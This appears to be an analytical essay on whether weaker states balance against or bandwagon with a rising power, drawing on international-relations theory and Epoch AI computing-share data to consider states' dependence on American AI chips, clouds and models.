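# Whether weaker states join or oppose a rapidly rising leader, and what dependence on a leader's AI would change

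## Balancing, bandwagoning and dependence on AI: the background

In the study of international relations, when one state becomes much stronger, a weaker state can balance against it, by allying with others or building up its own strength, or bandwagon by lining up behind it. *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics* (Fiammenghi, 2011) traces the question of which happens more often to a speech by Demosthenes, the Athenian orator of the fourth century BC. The question now also applies to artificial intelligence, because most of the world gets its most capable AI from companies in two countries, chiefly the United States.

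*Bandwagoning for Profit* (Schweller, 1994) explains why it matters whether states oppose or join a rising power. If they unite against it, conquest does not benefit the conqueror, and a great power can safely ignore most distant quarrels. If they join it, each success makes the next one easier, and small losses lead to others. Similarly, a large American lead in AI might push other states to pool money, talent and computing power to limit it, or they might become customers and partners and so add to it. Dependence complicates the choice because a state that opposes its supplier may lose the supply. It is unclear whether that risk is enough to stop a counter-coalition (a group of states that pool their strength to limit the leader) from forming at all.

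### What a weaker state can do

Balancing and bandwagoning are the ends of a range of responses to a stronger state. A government can also accommodate that state by making concessions to avoid a conflict, without necessarily becoming its ally. Or it can hedge by cooperating with the stronger state while keeping other options open in case relations worsen. Kuik (2026), in *Theorizing Hedging*, argues that states below great-power rank usually hedge under uncertainty.

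A weaker state can also stay out of the way. Historians call one version of this hiding. Elman, Elman and Schroeder (1995), in *History vs. Neo-realism*, describe how some of the smallest states in the German crisis of 1785 turned to international law and tried to form their own union because they could not stop Prussia or Austria by force. Another version is buck-passing, in which a state wants the rising power resisted but leaves others to do it. He and Feng (2023) list four options for secondary states caught between the United States and China: hedging, balancing, bandwagoning and buck-passing.

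These responses overlap. Dylan Motin, in a book reviewed by E-International Relations, treats accommodation as a milder form of bandwagoning and divides it by motive, into accommodation for survival and for profit. Stephen Walt, the theorist most closely associated with the view that states balance, came to regard balancing and bandwagoning as ideal types that real behaviour only approximates. According to the notes to the review essay *Alliances, balance, and stability* (1991), Walt advised states to align with one side while staying on cordial terms with the other, which sounds much like hedging. The claims that "most states hedge" and that "most states balance" can therefore describe some of the same behaviour.

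### Three definitions of bandwagoning

Bandwagoning is the most troublesome of these terms because the leading theorists define it differently. Kenneth Waltz, who brought it into general use in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), used it to mean joining the stronger coalition, and used balancing to mean joining the weaker one. Walt, in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), defined both terms by threat instead of strength. Balancing became allying with others against the main threat, and bandwagoning became "alignment with the source of danger". Schweller objects that aligning with the source of danger is really capitulation. In ordinary speech, people climb on a bandwagon because they expect it to win and want to share in the winnings, even if nobody has threatened them. He therefore argues that states bandwagon mostly for gain and balance to protect what they have.

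The share of states that bandwagon depends on how the term is defined. In a hypothetical case, a power called Northland overtakes its rival, Southland, so that Northland's side is the stronger one, and ten other states respond. Six of them border Northland and fear it. Five of those ally with Southland, and the sixth signs a treaty with Northland in the hope of being left alone. The other four lie across an ocean, don't fear Northland, and join it for trade and a share of whatever it wins. On Waltz's definition, the five states that joined the stronger side have bandwagoned, which is half of the ten. Walt's definition applies only to the six frightened states, and one of them has bandwagoned. Schweller would count the four of the ten that joined for gain and say that the frightened signatory capitulated.

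Schweller made roughly this complaint about the evidence. Walt looked only at states that faced a serious external threat, so unthreatened states that joined a winner for profit could not appear in his results. Walt could still be right about threatened states, but his finding that balancing is the rule applies only to them. Anyone who applies it to AI has to ask first whether the governments in question feel threatened by the United States.

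Some cases count as bandwagoning under one definition and balancing under another. For example, an Asian ally of the United States might buy American AI because it fears China. If the United States is the stronger power, the ally is bandwagoning in Waltz's sense. In Walt's sense it is balancing, because it has joined a partner against the state that threatens it. Defining bandwagoning broadly, as aligning with the stronger or more threatening side, covers both usages, but this is safe only when each count of cases is attributed to the scholar who made it.

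Scholars also disagree about what counts as balancing by the system as a whole. Suppose China alone matched the United States in AI while every other state aligned with the United States. As Fiammenghi explains, many scholars would say that balancing had not occurred, because most states chose not to balance. Others would say that it had worked, because one state's effort restored a rough balance. Under either definition, a middle power (in the AI debate, an advanced or influential state other than the United States and China) would have more room to maneuver with two rival AI suppliers than with one, even if no coalition ever formed.

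### Why speed matters

A government choosing sides today will have to live with the power the leader has later. Walt (1985), in *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power*, sees this as a reason to resist early, because states risk their survival if they "fail to curb a potential hegemon before it becomes too strong", and a state that allies with the dominant power must trust it to remain benevolent. The faster the leader grows, the less reliably today's balance of strength predicts the balance that the government will face later.

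Suppose the leader has four times the computing power of a possible coalition, and that the leader's computing power triples each year while the coalition's doubles. The ratio is six to one after a year and 13.5 to one after three. If it takes three years to negotiate a coalition and build its data centres, the members should judge the plan against the last figure. One government could reasonably conclude from this forecast that it must act at once, while the ratio is still four to one, and another that the coalition would be hopeless by the time it was ready, so it had better join the leader now, while it can still get something in return for its support. The speed of the leader's rise does not settle whether states resist or join, but it makes hedging riskier, because hedging is largely a way of waiting and the gap grows in the meantime.

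Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts the biggest American technology companies' spending on computing clusters this year at about $670 billion, or roughly 2 percent of US GDP. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites estimates that the cost of leading-edge AI rises by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, so the amount a state must spend to catch up keeps growing.

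### Three layers of dependence

A state can depend on foreign AI at three layers: the models, the chips that run them, and the cloud data centres that house the chips. Different parties control each layer, and a cut-off would take effect at a different speed in each.

Most users, such as ministries and banks, reach the most capable models over the internet, by sending requests to data centres that the developer owns or rents. The developer keeps the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make the model work. It can therefore close an account or block a country remotely, and its own government can order it to. This can happen within days, as it did in June 2026, when a US licensing order led the developer Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models worldwide. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are a partial exception, because nobody can recall a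 copy that a user already holds. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba now lead in releasing them. But a downloaded model still needs chips to run on, and the developer may decline to publish the next version.

The supply of AI chips depends heavily on two companies. According to Stanford HAI, Nvidia, an American designer, accounts for over 60 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. Washington can restrict access to these chips through export licences. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule capping exports of computing power to most countries, which Washington later rescinded. Refusing a licence stops new deliveries but leaves installed chips running, so the damage builds more slowly than with a blocked account. Even so, if world capacity kept growing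 3.3-fold a year, a country whose stock stayed the same would lose about nine-tenths of its share in two years.

Governments and firms rent computing power from cloud companies, which own large numbers of data centres. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chip sales and ownership, estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. A cloud company can suspend a customer, much as a model developer can. Locating the data centre in the customer's own country does not remove this risk. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026), a Washington think tank, points out that chips, frontier models (those among the most capable) and cloud infrastructure remain American in origin or under American control even when a local company builds and runs the facility.

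Each layer also depends on the one below it, so a national language model that runs on a rented American cloud is exposed at the cloud layer, and a state-owned data centre is exposed at the chip layer. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* indexes 184 government-backed projects to gain more control over AI, and 59 percent of them are infrastructure such as data centres and supercomputers. Much of the spending on that infrastructure presumably goes to imported chips. If so, it replaces a dependence that a supplier could exploit within days with one that would take a year or two to do harm, which is a real but limited gain in security.

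### How concentrated the layers are

According to the most widely circulated figures, the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power and China has 15 percent. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites these as the shares the two countries "control", and describes everyone else as caught in "weaponized interdependence", meaning that a state at the centre of a network can coerce those who rely on it. The figures come from an Epoch AI estimate for May 2025, which measured only the combined performance of clusters of GPUs, the processors on which most AI runs, by the country where each cluster is located. Other measures Epoch has published since then give different figures.

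| What Epoch AI measured | United States | China | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of GPU clusters, by location | about 75% | 15% | May 2025 |
| AI computing power, by the country where it ended up | 72% | about 10% | since 2022, published October 2026 |
| AI computing power, by owner | 71% (five companies alone) | just over 5% | end of 2025 |

The destination figures, from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, draw on customs records and include the chips that China makes for itself. The ownership figure for China, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch's median estimate, which has a wide range around it, is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's total at the end of 2025. Including them would raise China's share from 5 percent to over 7 percent. The destination row is probably the most useful for judging who could join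 a counter-coalition. It leaves roughly 18 percent of the world's AI computing power for every other country combined, and part of that is in data centres that American companies own.

In a chart the writer Dror Poleg made from Epoch's database of notable models, the United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) find in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that no developer headquartered in the twenty jurisdictions they studied, which include the European Union, had reached a Californian law's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training by the end of July 2026. The closest were Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada.

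The United States leads China by much more in chips than in models. The gap in chips is vast and may be growing. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main producer, to turn out less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. In models, Rogelberg (2026), reporting on the Stanford index, writes that China has nearly closed the gap in Arena scores, a measure of the relative performance of chatbots. The gap is clearer on harder tasks. When British and American government evaluators set models to break into a simulated company network in July 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average and the leading American models completed 28.5, as Woodward and Rogoyski report. A dependent state that wants a second supplier can therefore find a fairly good one for models, but mostly cannot find one for chips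 in quantity.

### Four positions

There are four views on what weaker states will do in such a position. Waltz and Walt hold that states mostly resist, though Waltz thinks they react to power and Walt thinks they react to threat. Schweller holds that many states willingly join a rising power because they hope to gain from its success. Fiammenghi argues that a state can get so far ahead that no group of others could defeat it, and that the others can then only bandwagon. Scholars of hedging such as Kuik offer grounds for a fourth view, that a dependent state can avoid both resisting and bandwagoning and still keep some bargaining power.

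## The view that states usually resist a threatening power

### Why the weaker side is safer

No authority stands above states to protect them, so Waltz argues that each must look after its own survival. The strongest state is usually the one best placed to end another's independence. In a passage quoted in Walt's *Testing Theories of Alliance Formation* (1988), Waltz wrote that secondary states "flock to the weaker side" because the stronger side threatens them. They are also treated better on the weaker side. Walt similarly argued in 1985 that a state has more influence if it joins the more vulnerable side.

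Shares of computing power give a rough idea of how much more a country would contribute to a weaker coalition than to the leader's. A country with 3 percent of the world's AI computing power would supply 4 percent of the combined total if it joined the United States, which has about 72 percent, so the United States would lose little without it. If the country instead joined a coalition of every state except the United States and China, it would supply a sixth of the coalition's computing power, which would be about 18 percent of the world's total.

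Waltz's claim applies only if states are free to choose and the coalition becomes strong enough to deter an attack. A coalition with 18 percent of the world's computing power, facing a leader with 72 percent, might well be too weak to deter one. Waltz also did not expect weak states to defy strong ones regardless of the odds. Schweller quotes his remark that the weak may hold back from opposing the strong "simply because it is not sensible to tangle with them".

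Walt thinks history supports the general argument. He told The International Security Podcast that almost every state that tried to dominate its region failed, including France under Louis XIV and Napoleon, and Germany twice. In *Hedging on Hegemony* he expects a Chinese attempt in Asia to fail too. Americans who favour a restrained foreign policy apply the same reasoning to their own country. Defense Priorities (2024), a Washington think tank, describes their view that pursuing global hegemony is self-defeating because it provokes other powers to balance. But the European bids Walt lists all involved invading neighbouring countries, and a lead in computing may not alarm other states as much.

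### From power to threat

The largest coalitions of the twentieth century are hard to reconcile with Waltz's version, in which states flock to the weaker side, because by Walt's figures they formed on the stronger side. In the First World War, Britain, France and Russia had 27.9 percent of world industrial production, compared with 19.2 percent for Germany and Austria-Hungary. The allied share rose to 51.7 percent after Russia dropped out and the United States came in. In the Second World War, American, British and Soviet defence spending exceeded Germany's by about 4.5 to 1. In 1950 the United States produced about 40 percent of the world's output and the Soviet Union 13.5 percent, yet Western Europe sided with the Americans.

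Walt's solution is that states balance against threats, and that power is only one of four things that make a state threatening. The first, aggregate power, is the state's total resources, such as population, industry and armed forces. The second is geographic proximity, because a nearby state can usually do more harm than a distant one. The third is offensive capability, the ability to attack others successfully without intolerable losses, so a country with a large tank army frightens its neighbours more than an equally rich country with fortifications. The fourth is how aggressive other governments believe the state's intentions are. Germany was weaker overall than the coalitions that fought it, but it was close to most of its opponents, heavily armed and, by 1939, plainly aggressive.

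The four components don't add up to a single score. Walt concedes that a balance of threats would be difficult to measure, but replies that the balance of power is too. His reply is fair, but analysts still have to rely heavily on judgment when one component is high and another is low.

A frightened state could also seek safety by joining the state it fears. Walt objects that it would then have to trust the stronger state to stay friendly. In *The Origins of Alliances*, he adds that members of a balancing alliance have their own reasons to keep their word, since each is defending itself. A dominant state has no such reason to spare a weak partner, so it must sacrifice something to show that it won't turn on that partner. A leader in AI gives up almost nothing by promising continued access. Letting a customer keep a working copy of a model's weights would be more convincing, because the leader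 could not take the copy back.

Walt does expect some bandwagoning. Slantchev (2001), in a review of *The Origins of Alliances*, lists three conditions that make it more likely:

- The state is too weak to add much to a defensive coalition but can still bring the threatening power's anger on itself.
- It has no useful allies.
- A war is under way and its outcome looks certain. Balancing is usual in peacetime and early in a war, when it can still deter or defeat the aggressor.

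A state that bandwagons is typically hoping that the threatening power will moderate its aims.

### The Middle East from 1955 to 1979

Walt's main evidence is a survey of alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979. He counted informal security cooperation as well as formal treaties, and asked whether states allied against the main threat they faced or with it. The region was a reasonable place to test the theory because rival explanations were also plausible there. Arab nationalism gave governments an ideological reason to unite, and both superpowers were offering money and weapons.

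Slantchev summarises the results as showing that external threats were the most frequent cause of alliances, and that balancing was far more common than bandwagoning. Alliances around Egypt under Gamal Abdel Nasser followed this pattern. In 1955 Iraq joined the Baghdad Pact, an alliance with Britain, Turkey, Iran and Pakistan, as part of its bid to lead the Arab states. Syria and Saudi Arabia feared the pact and sided with Egypt, and by the Suez crisis of 1956 Jordan and Yemen had too. But this success made Nasser a greater threat to his neighbours than Iraq had been, and Saudi Arabia and Jordan soon broke with him and formed a counter-alliance with Iraq. When Egypt and Syria merged in 1958, Jordan and Iraq responded by forming their own federation.

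Jordan's part in this closely fits Walt's exceptions. It had accepted Nasser's leadership partly because he could use nationalist feeling to intimidate a vulnerable government, which looks like bandwagoning in Walt's sense. It stopped following him after the Eisenhower Doctrine offered American support to Middle Eastern governments. A weak state can evidently stop bandwagoning quickly once another protector appears.

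Walt also found that the two superpowers picked partners to balance each other, while regional states paid little attention to the global balance and allied against their neighbours. Schweller notes that no critic had surveyed the region as extensively as Walt, but he also argues that Walt's choice of cases favours balancing.

The survey also examined whether foreign aid wins allies. In the opening chapter of *The Origins of Alliances*, Walt concludes that aid is not by itself a powerful cause of alignment, and that it gives the donor little leverage "except under very unusual conditions". Slantchev reports that under these conditions the donor must be the only source of something important, depend on the recipient less than the recipient depends on it, care more than the recipient about the issue in dispute, and be politically able at home to raise or cut the supply.

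Cold War donors rarely met all four conditions. Recipients could turn to the other superpower, and they usually cared more about the issue and bargained harder than the donor did. Aid could also reduce the donor's influence by making the recipient stronger and less in need of advice. The Soviet Union armed Egypt heavily but could not control Nasser. His successor, Anwar Sadat, gradually abandoned Moscow and made a separate peace with Israel.

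American AI comes closer to meeting the first condition than Soviet arms did. Egypt could turn to a second superpower, but a state that wants advanced chips in quantity has hardly any supplier outside American control. Walt's finding that aid does not secure loyalty is therefore weaker evidence about chips than about weapons. But the other conditions still matter. For example, a dependent government may well care more than Washington does about a dispute over its own privacy laws.

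### Whether weak states resist too

Most states that depend on foreign AI are far weaker than the leader, so Walt's exception for weak states could cover much of the world. His 1988 study of Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan includes a hard case for the exception. After the Second World War, Soviet troops stayed in northern Iran, where Azerbaijani and Kurdish rebels had set up their own republics. The Iranian prime minister, Ahmad Qavam, at first made concessions. He agreed to an oil deal but made it subject to approval by a parliament that Iran could not elect while Soviet troops remained. In August 1946 he invited three members of the communist Tudeh Party into his cabinet.

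Conciliation had not worked, and by late September Qavam was considering a sharp change of policy. He and the Shah repeatedly asked the American ambassador what help they could expect, but received cautious replies. In October Qavam removed the Tudeh ministers anyway, and the government then reasserted its authority in Azerbaijan. The United States announced a modest sale of military equipment only after the ministers had gone. Walt reads this as balancing by a weak state that had little assurance of support, though some historians think the ambassador's private urging was decisive. A count of such cases can also depend heavily on timing, since the same government looked accommodating in August and defiant in November.

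*Do Weak States Bandwagon?* (Labs, 1992) argues against the idea that weakness usually leads to bandwagoning. The debate rested on theory and small numbers of cases until Lauer (2017) tested the question statistically in *Aliančné správanie štátov v teórii rovnováhy moci*. Lauer's data cover 27 European and 10 South American states from 1816 to 1939, with one observation per state per year. For each observation, Lauer identified the main threat by scoring other states in the region on strength and nearness, weighted equally. Lauer counted an alliance with the main threat as bandwagoning and an alliance with any other state as balancing.

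Out of 2,670 observations, 896 were balancing and 68 were bandwagoning, a ratio of about 13 to 1. Nearly two-thirds were neither, so in a typical year a typical state did not choose a side. The ratio probably overstates the support for Walt, because the coding favors balancing. Lauer would record balancing even if two states allied for reasons unrelated to the main threat. Lauer also disregarded multilateral alliances that included the main threat, which could hide some bandwagoning. The German and Italian states that unification later absorbed were left out for lack of data.

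Lauer found that weaker states balance less, and therefore denied that Labs's conclusion holds in general. In Europe, weaker states were less likely to ally against their main threat, but weakness did not reliably predict bandwagoning, which is consistent with weak states taking neither side. In South America, weakness made bandwagoning more likely and had no clear effect on balancing.

The effect of having potential allies also differed between the continents. Having more of them was associated with more balancing in Europe, as Walt would expect, but with less in South America, where Lauer suspects that states left the balancing to each other. A coalition against an AI leader might therefore not form even if many states could join it.

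Democracies balanced less on both continents. Schweller describes an older dispute about this. Robert Kaufman argued that the Western democracies' slow response to Hitler was evidence against Walt's theory, because the danger was obvious. Walt replied that Hitler's intentions were ambiguous before the Munich agreement of 1938, and that the democracies responded vigorously after March 1939. Lauer's result suggests that Kaufman's point applies beyond the 1930s. Many of the states best able to form an AI coalition are democracies, so they might balance late even if they wanted to balance.

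Research on why weak states bandwagon was thin for a long time. In *Revisiting the Bandwagoning Hypothesis*, Carter (2022) observed that many of the theories still lacked empirical tests. Motin (2024), in *Bandwagoning in International Relations*, found that few neighbours of China or Russia had bandwagoned with either. The book examines seven states: Armenia, Belarus, Serbia, Cambodia, Myanmar, North Korea and Pakistan. According to Motin, the only states that bandwagoned both had a conflict with a third rival and received little American help. Weakness and nearness to a great power were evidently not enough, since many other neighbours had both.

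### How threatening an AI leader would look

Some of the four components of threat would make an AI leader seem more threatening, and others less. Aggregate power is the most straightforward, because the United States has most of the world's AI computing power. If AI adds a great deal to economic and military strength, both Waltz and Walt would expect other states to grow more alarmed. Lauer notes that Waltz thought states rely mainly on building up their own strength when there are only two great powers. On that view, balancing against an AI leader would be more likely to appear in China's own spending on chips and models than in a coalition of smaller states.

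Whether proximity matters depends on the kind of harm a government fears. Most countries are an ocean away from the United States, and distance protects them from invasion. Levy and Thompson, in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, are not surprised that no coalition formed against American power after the Cold War. As Lauer explains their argument, naval powers have small armies and seldom threaten the territory of land powers, so land powers don't balance against them in the usual way. An AI leader whose influence runs through commerce and networks might also meet less resistance. But distance doesn't protect countries from being cut off. When Anthropic switched off its two most advanced models in June 2026, customers lost access however far away they were.

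The same distinction applies to offensive capability. Models that can break into computer networks are a weapon, and the leading American models completed most of a simulated attack set by government evaluators in July 2026. The leader could also coerce other states by suspending a service that a ministry or hospital relies on. Neither capability lets the leader occupy territory, which was the main danger to the states that Walt and Lauer studied. If AI gave its owner a clear military advantage, the owner's offensive capability would rise sharply and the historical evidence would apply more directly.

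Perceived intentions may well decide whether a state balances against a stronger power, because proximity and offensive capability are so ambiguous. In 1987 Walt thought the United States need not worry much about allies defecting, because it did not look threatening and most countries were inclined to align with it. By the same reasoning, a government that regards the United States as benign will not balance against it, however large the American lead in AI becomes.

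The forecasts for Poland and Brazil differ widely. Russia is close to Poland, has an army that could attack it and has invaded Ukraine. Under Walt's theory, Poland would treat Russia as the main threat and welcome American AI as part of its defence, so its dependence on the United States would count as balancing against Russia. Brazil has no comparable neighbour, and the United States is the strongest state in its hemisphere. Brazil has more reason than Poland to worry about American power, but whether it would resist depends on what it thinks the United States intends.

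Even a government that felt threatened might fall under Walt's exceptions. A state with few chips and no leading developer adds little to a coalition, yet it could lose access to American models within days. Useful allies are also scarce, because the only other large AI power, China, has about a tenth of the world's AI computing power and few chips to spare. No war is being decided, but a government that believed the AI race was already over might reason as if it were in such a war. Motin's pattern suggests that the first states to side with the leader would be those with a hostile neighbour and no second supplier willing to help them.

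The exceptions are much less convincing for countries such as Japan, South Korea, Germany, France and Britain, which are rich, could add substantially to a coalition, and would have one another as allies. If they came to see the United States as their main threat and still sided with it, that would be strong evidence against Walt's theory. Siding with it because they felt safe would be consistent with the theory, which never predicted that unthreatened states would balance.

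However, a defender of the theory could explain away almost any alignment after the fact by saying that the state hadn't felt threatened. Lauer left intentions out of the data because they are hard to measure. A fair test would need evidence from before these governments chose their AI suppliers, such as defence reviews, showing what they feared.

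## The view that states often join the stronger side for gain

Walt's theory does not cover governments that feel safe from the United States, as many of those now buying American AI probably do. Schweller starts from such states and argues that they often join a rising power willingly because they expect a share of what it wins.

### The states that Walt left out

Walt studied only threatened states, so his survey excluded unthreatened ones that joined the stronger side for profit. He did recognize the motive, having listed a share of the spoils as one of two reasons to bandwagon. His examples included Mussolini's declaration of war on France in 1940 and Russia's entry into the war against Japan in 1945. Schweller replies that neither government acted mainly out of fear, so neither case fits a definition of bandwagoning as giving in.

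The same gap weakens Labs's finding that weak states seldom bandwagon. Labs studied only small states trying to keep what they had, and he acknowledged that he did not consider states that bandwagoned for spoils.

Schweller borrows an analogy from Arnold Wolfers, an earlier theorist of international politics. Almost everyone in a burning house runs for the exits, so watching them reveals little about what they would do on an ordinary day. Similarly, a strong state with allies will usually resist an obvious aggressor. A harder test of the balancing view is whether a state that nobody directly threatens still balances to protect its long-term security. In AI, such a state might feel safe from the United States but still help pay for rival data centres purely to limit American power.

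### Avoiding losses and making gains

Schweller does not regard balancing and bandwagoning as opposites, because states balance to protect what they have and usually bandwagon for gain. Balancing always requires sacrifices, and bandwagoners expect to make few. He thinks the opposite of balancing is aggression, since satisfied states balance only when a dissatisfied state puts pressure on them. A rising power can therefore lead some states to balance against it while others join it.

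This is also why Schweller disagrees with Waltz, who wrote that the first concern of states is to maintain their position. That is true of status quo states, which mainly want to keep what they have, but not of revisionist states, which mainly want to change the existing order in their favour. In 1940 the British ambassador to Moscow, Stafford Cripps, urged Stalin to help restore the European balance of power against Germany. Stalin answered that the old balance had oppressed the Soviet Union as well as Germany, and that he would work to prevent its return. Schweller takes such cases to mean that governments choose sides mainly by whether their political goals are compatible. Stalin's choice did not keep the Soviet Union safe, however, as Germany invaded it in 1941.

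A leader can attract followers by offering rewards. Before attacking the Dutch in 1672, Louis XIV of France promised Charles II of England £225,000 a year and territory around the Scheldt estuary, and offered subsidies to several German princes who had opposed him. Sweden also changed sides. Schweller thinks force works less well than rewards, because a state that joins unwillingly will desert at the first opportunity.

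Schweller's claim that bandwagoning rarely harms the states that do it is less convincing. Italy suffered heavily for siding with Hitler. Schweller points out that this happened because Italy ended up on the weaker side once the United States entered the war, but Mussolini could not have known that in 1940. States that bandwagon expect to lose little, and they can be badly wrong.

### Four kinds of bandwagoning

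In *jackal* bandwagoning, a lesser revisionist state follows a stronger one for a share of the spoils. After the Munich agreement of 1938, Germany and Italy pressed Czechoslovakia to give Hungary a strip of southern Slovakia, and in March 1939 Hitler let Hungary take the rest of Ruthenia, in the east of the country. Hungary brought its foreign policy into line with Germany's and left the League of Nations that April. A leader that is already stronger than its opponents may not need such a partner's help, but Schweller explains that the leader rewards the partner anyway to stop it from joining the other side.

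*Piling on* happens when a war is already decided. Turkey wanted to stay neutral in the Second World War, but the Allies announced that only countries that had entered the war by March 1, 1945, could attend the founding conference of the United Nations. Turkey declared war on Germany and Japan on February 23.

States can also join a side because they believe it represents the *wave of the future*. Many poorer countries saw communism this way during the Cold War, and Schweller argues that the launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, won over more of them than Soviet military pressure could. These countries needed no threats or bribes because they thought they could profit from communism as the Soviet Union and China had.

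In the *domino* kind, an outside event prompts one state to move, and its neighbours then follow. Schweller's hopeful example was the 1993 accord between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization. When he wrote, Jordan, Syria and Lebanon were each reportedly seeking a settlement of their own. Jordan signed a peace treaty in 1994, but Syria and Lebanon did not.

These examples fit his general claim unevenly. He writes that the prospect of gain motivates every kind of bandwagoning, yet Turkey acted under pressure, and he allows that other states pile on because they fear punishment by the victors. Some of what he counts as bandwagoning is therefore close to the capitulation that he criticises Walt for counting. The wave-of-the-future cases have a different weakness, because a country that adopted communism, or later abandoned it, was changing its own system of government, which is not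 the same as allying with a particular state. The jackal cases are his strongest evidence that states join without being threatened.

### Measuring what a state wants

Schweller proposes measuring a state's interest as *x* − *y*, where *x* is how much the state would sacrifice to gain more of what it values and *y* is how much it would sacrifice to keep what it already has. The result is negative for status quo states and positive for revisionist ones.

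Estmark, an invented state, is a rich trading country that is content with its borders and markets. It would accept losses of 9 to keep them but only 2 to gain more, so its interest is 2 − 9 = −7. Velia, also invented, wants a province that its neighbour holds. It would accept losses of 8 to get the province and 6 to keep what it has, so its interest is 8 − 6 = +2. Schweller would call Velia a jackal, and Estmark a lion if it is also a great power. Wolves, such as Hitler's Germany, are at the far positive end of the scale and will risk everything they have. Lambs are a little below zero and will accept only small losses, whether to keep what they have or to gain more.

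Now suppose a third state rises quickly. If it wants to change the existing borders and offers Velia the province, Velia will join it. Estmark will resist, or leave that to others. But if the rising state wants to keep the existing borders, Estmark should be glad to join it, even though the rising state is the stronger side. Velia would then have little reason to join unless the rising state was about to win a war and had spoils to share. In either case, Waltz would expect both states to prefer the weaker side if they were free to choose.

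Subtracting *y* from *x* hides how large each value is. A state with *x* = 1 and *y* = 2 has the same score, −1, as a state with *x* = 8 and *y* = 9. The first will hardly exert itself for anything, which is how Schweller describes a lamb, while the second will fight hard both to keep what it has and to gain more. Anyone using the measure needs both numbers as well as the difference.

He concedes that "status quo" and "revisionist" are hard to define, and he gives no way to estimate *x* and *y* before a state acts. An analyst who infers them from the side the state chose cannot then use them to explain that choice. Walt's use of perceived intentions has much the same problem.

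### The dispute over European history

The historian Paul Schroeder made a broader case against the balancing view in *Historical Reality vs. Neo-Realist Theory* (1994). He found that European states facing a threat often hid from it, for example by declaring neutrality. Others tried to transcend the conflict, by which he meant settling the underlying problem through shared rules or institutions, and many joined the stronger side. Balancing against a would-be hegemon was less common, and governments often fell back on it after something else had failed. Schroeder's definition of bandwagoning is wider than joining for profit because it also includes states that joined for protection.

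Elman and Elman replied that Schroeder had read Waltz too narrowly. Waltz tried to explain why balances of power tend to form in the system as a whole, which does not require every state to balance every time. A state that hides or joins the stronger side may still be trying to survive, as Waltz assumed states do. This reply defends Waltz's theory but makes it less useful for predicting what Japan or Brazil will do about American AI, since almost any choice would be compatible with it.

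The political scientist John Vasquez later argued that realism, the tradition of Waltz, Walt and Schweller, was degenerating, citing disagreements among its adherents. Walt (1997), in *The Progressive Power of Realism*, answered that Vasquez had mistaken healthy variety for decline and relied on a model of scientific progress that most historians and philosophers of science had abandoned. In the same exchange, Schweller (1997), in *New Realist Research on Alliances*, wrote that states have clearly both joined and opposed the stronger side, and that the useful question is under what conditions they do each. He presented this research as refining Waltz's proposition, a more modest position than he had taken three years earlier.

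Whiteneck (2001), in *Long-term bandwagoning and short-term balancing*, disputes Schroeder's reading of the wars against revolutionary and Napoleonic France. Schroeder had relied heavily on these wars, in which he saw states moving back and forth between the French and British sides. Whiteneck answers that most of them came to terms with France only because it had beaten them. He lists ten occasions between 1793 and 1807 on which a state left a British-led coalition, none of which he attributes to a French reward. Seven followed military losses, invasion or occupation, and an eighth followed a threat to invade Spain. The other two followed a Prussian quarrel over Polish territory and the accession of a Russian tsar who disliked Britain.

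The list has its own bias, because it includes only states that had first joined a coalition against France. It therefore omits Napoleon's German allies, which Schweller says joined him for territory. Both scholars discuss Russia, which made an alliance with Napoleon in 1807 after losing the battle of Friedland. Schweller emphasises Napoleon's offer of a frontier on the Vistula and control over Finland and European Turkey. Whiteneck calls the settlement a humiliating peace that the tsar signed to save his army and his country. Defeat seems the better explanation for why Russia stopped fighting. The rewards may explain why it went further and became an ally, though the two scholars disagree about why Russia failed to help Austria in 1809. Schweller attributes this to loyalty to Napoleon, while Whiteneck thinks the Russian army had not recovered.

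Whiteneck also uses a small game to explain why the same states kept returning to the fight. He ranks the outcomes for each side from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). France does better by threatening than by offering rewards, whatever the other state does. Without active British leadership, a threatened state such as Austria scores 2 if it stays out of a coalition and 1 if it joins, so it stays out. Once Britain commits money, ships and troops, Austria scores 4 if it joins and 1 if it stays out. Its preferences can therefore look like bandwagoning in one year and balancing in another, depending on whether it has a strong partner. If this is right, a period without resistance to an AI leader would be poor evidence that states don't want to resist.

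Other critics of Walt focused on domestic politics. Deborah Larson argued that a fragile government may bandwagon to stay in power, because a great power can give it economic help and some prestige, and stop backing its domestic enemies. Steven David argued that the rulers of such governments often appease one foreign adversary to deal with a more dangerous enemy, frequently one at home. Schweller thinks Walt can answer both. These governments are weak by Walt's own measures, so he already expects more of them to bandwagon. A ruler who appeases a lesser enemy to concentrate on a more dangerous one is still balancing against the greatest threat. Schweller also accepts Walt's answer to Kaufman about the democracies' slow response to Hitler. He thinks Walt had been winning the debate because nearly all of Walt's critics shared the premise that alliances are responses to threats.

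### AI access as a reward

An AI leader can reward states that join it with access to frontier models and advanced chips, investment in data centres, and a place in its supply chain as a host, manufacturer or supplier of materials, though it has little territory to offer. The United Arab Emirates' AI agreements with the United States are a likely example of joining on these terms.

The United States might offer generous terms to a country it does not need, to keep that country out of a rival project. A partner with a few percent of the world's AI computing power adds little to the United States, but its absence would badly weaken a coalition of other states. Schweller gives a similar reason for why leaders reward jackals.

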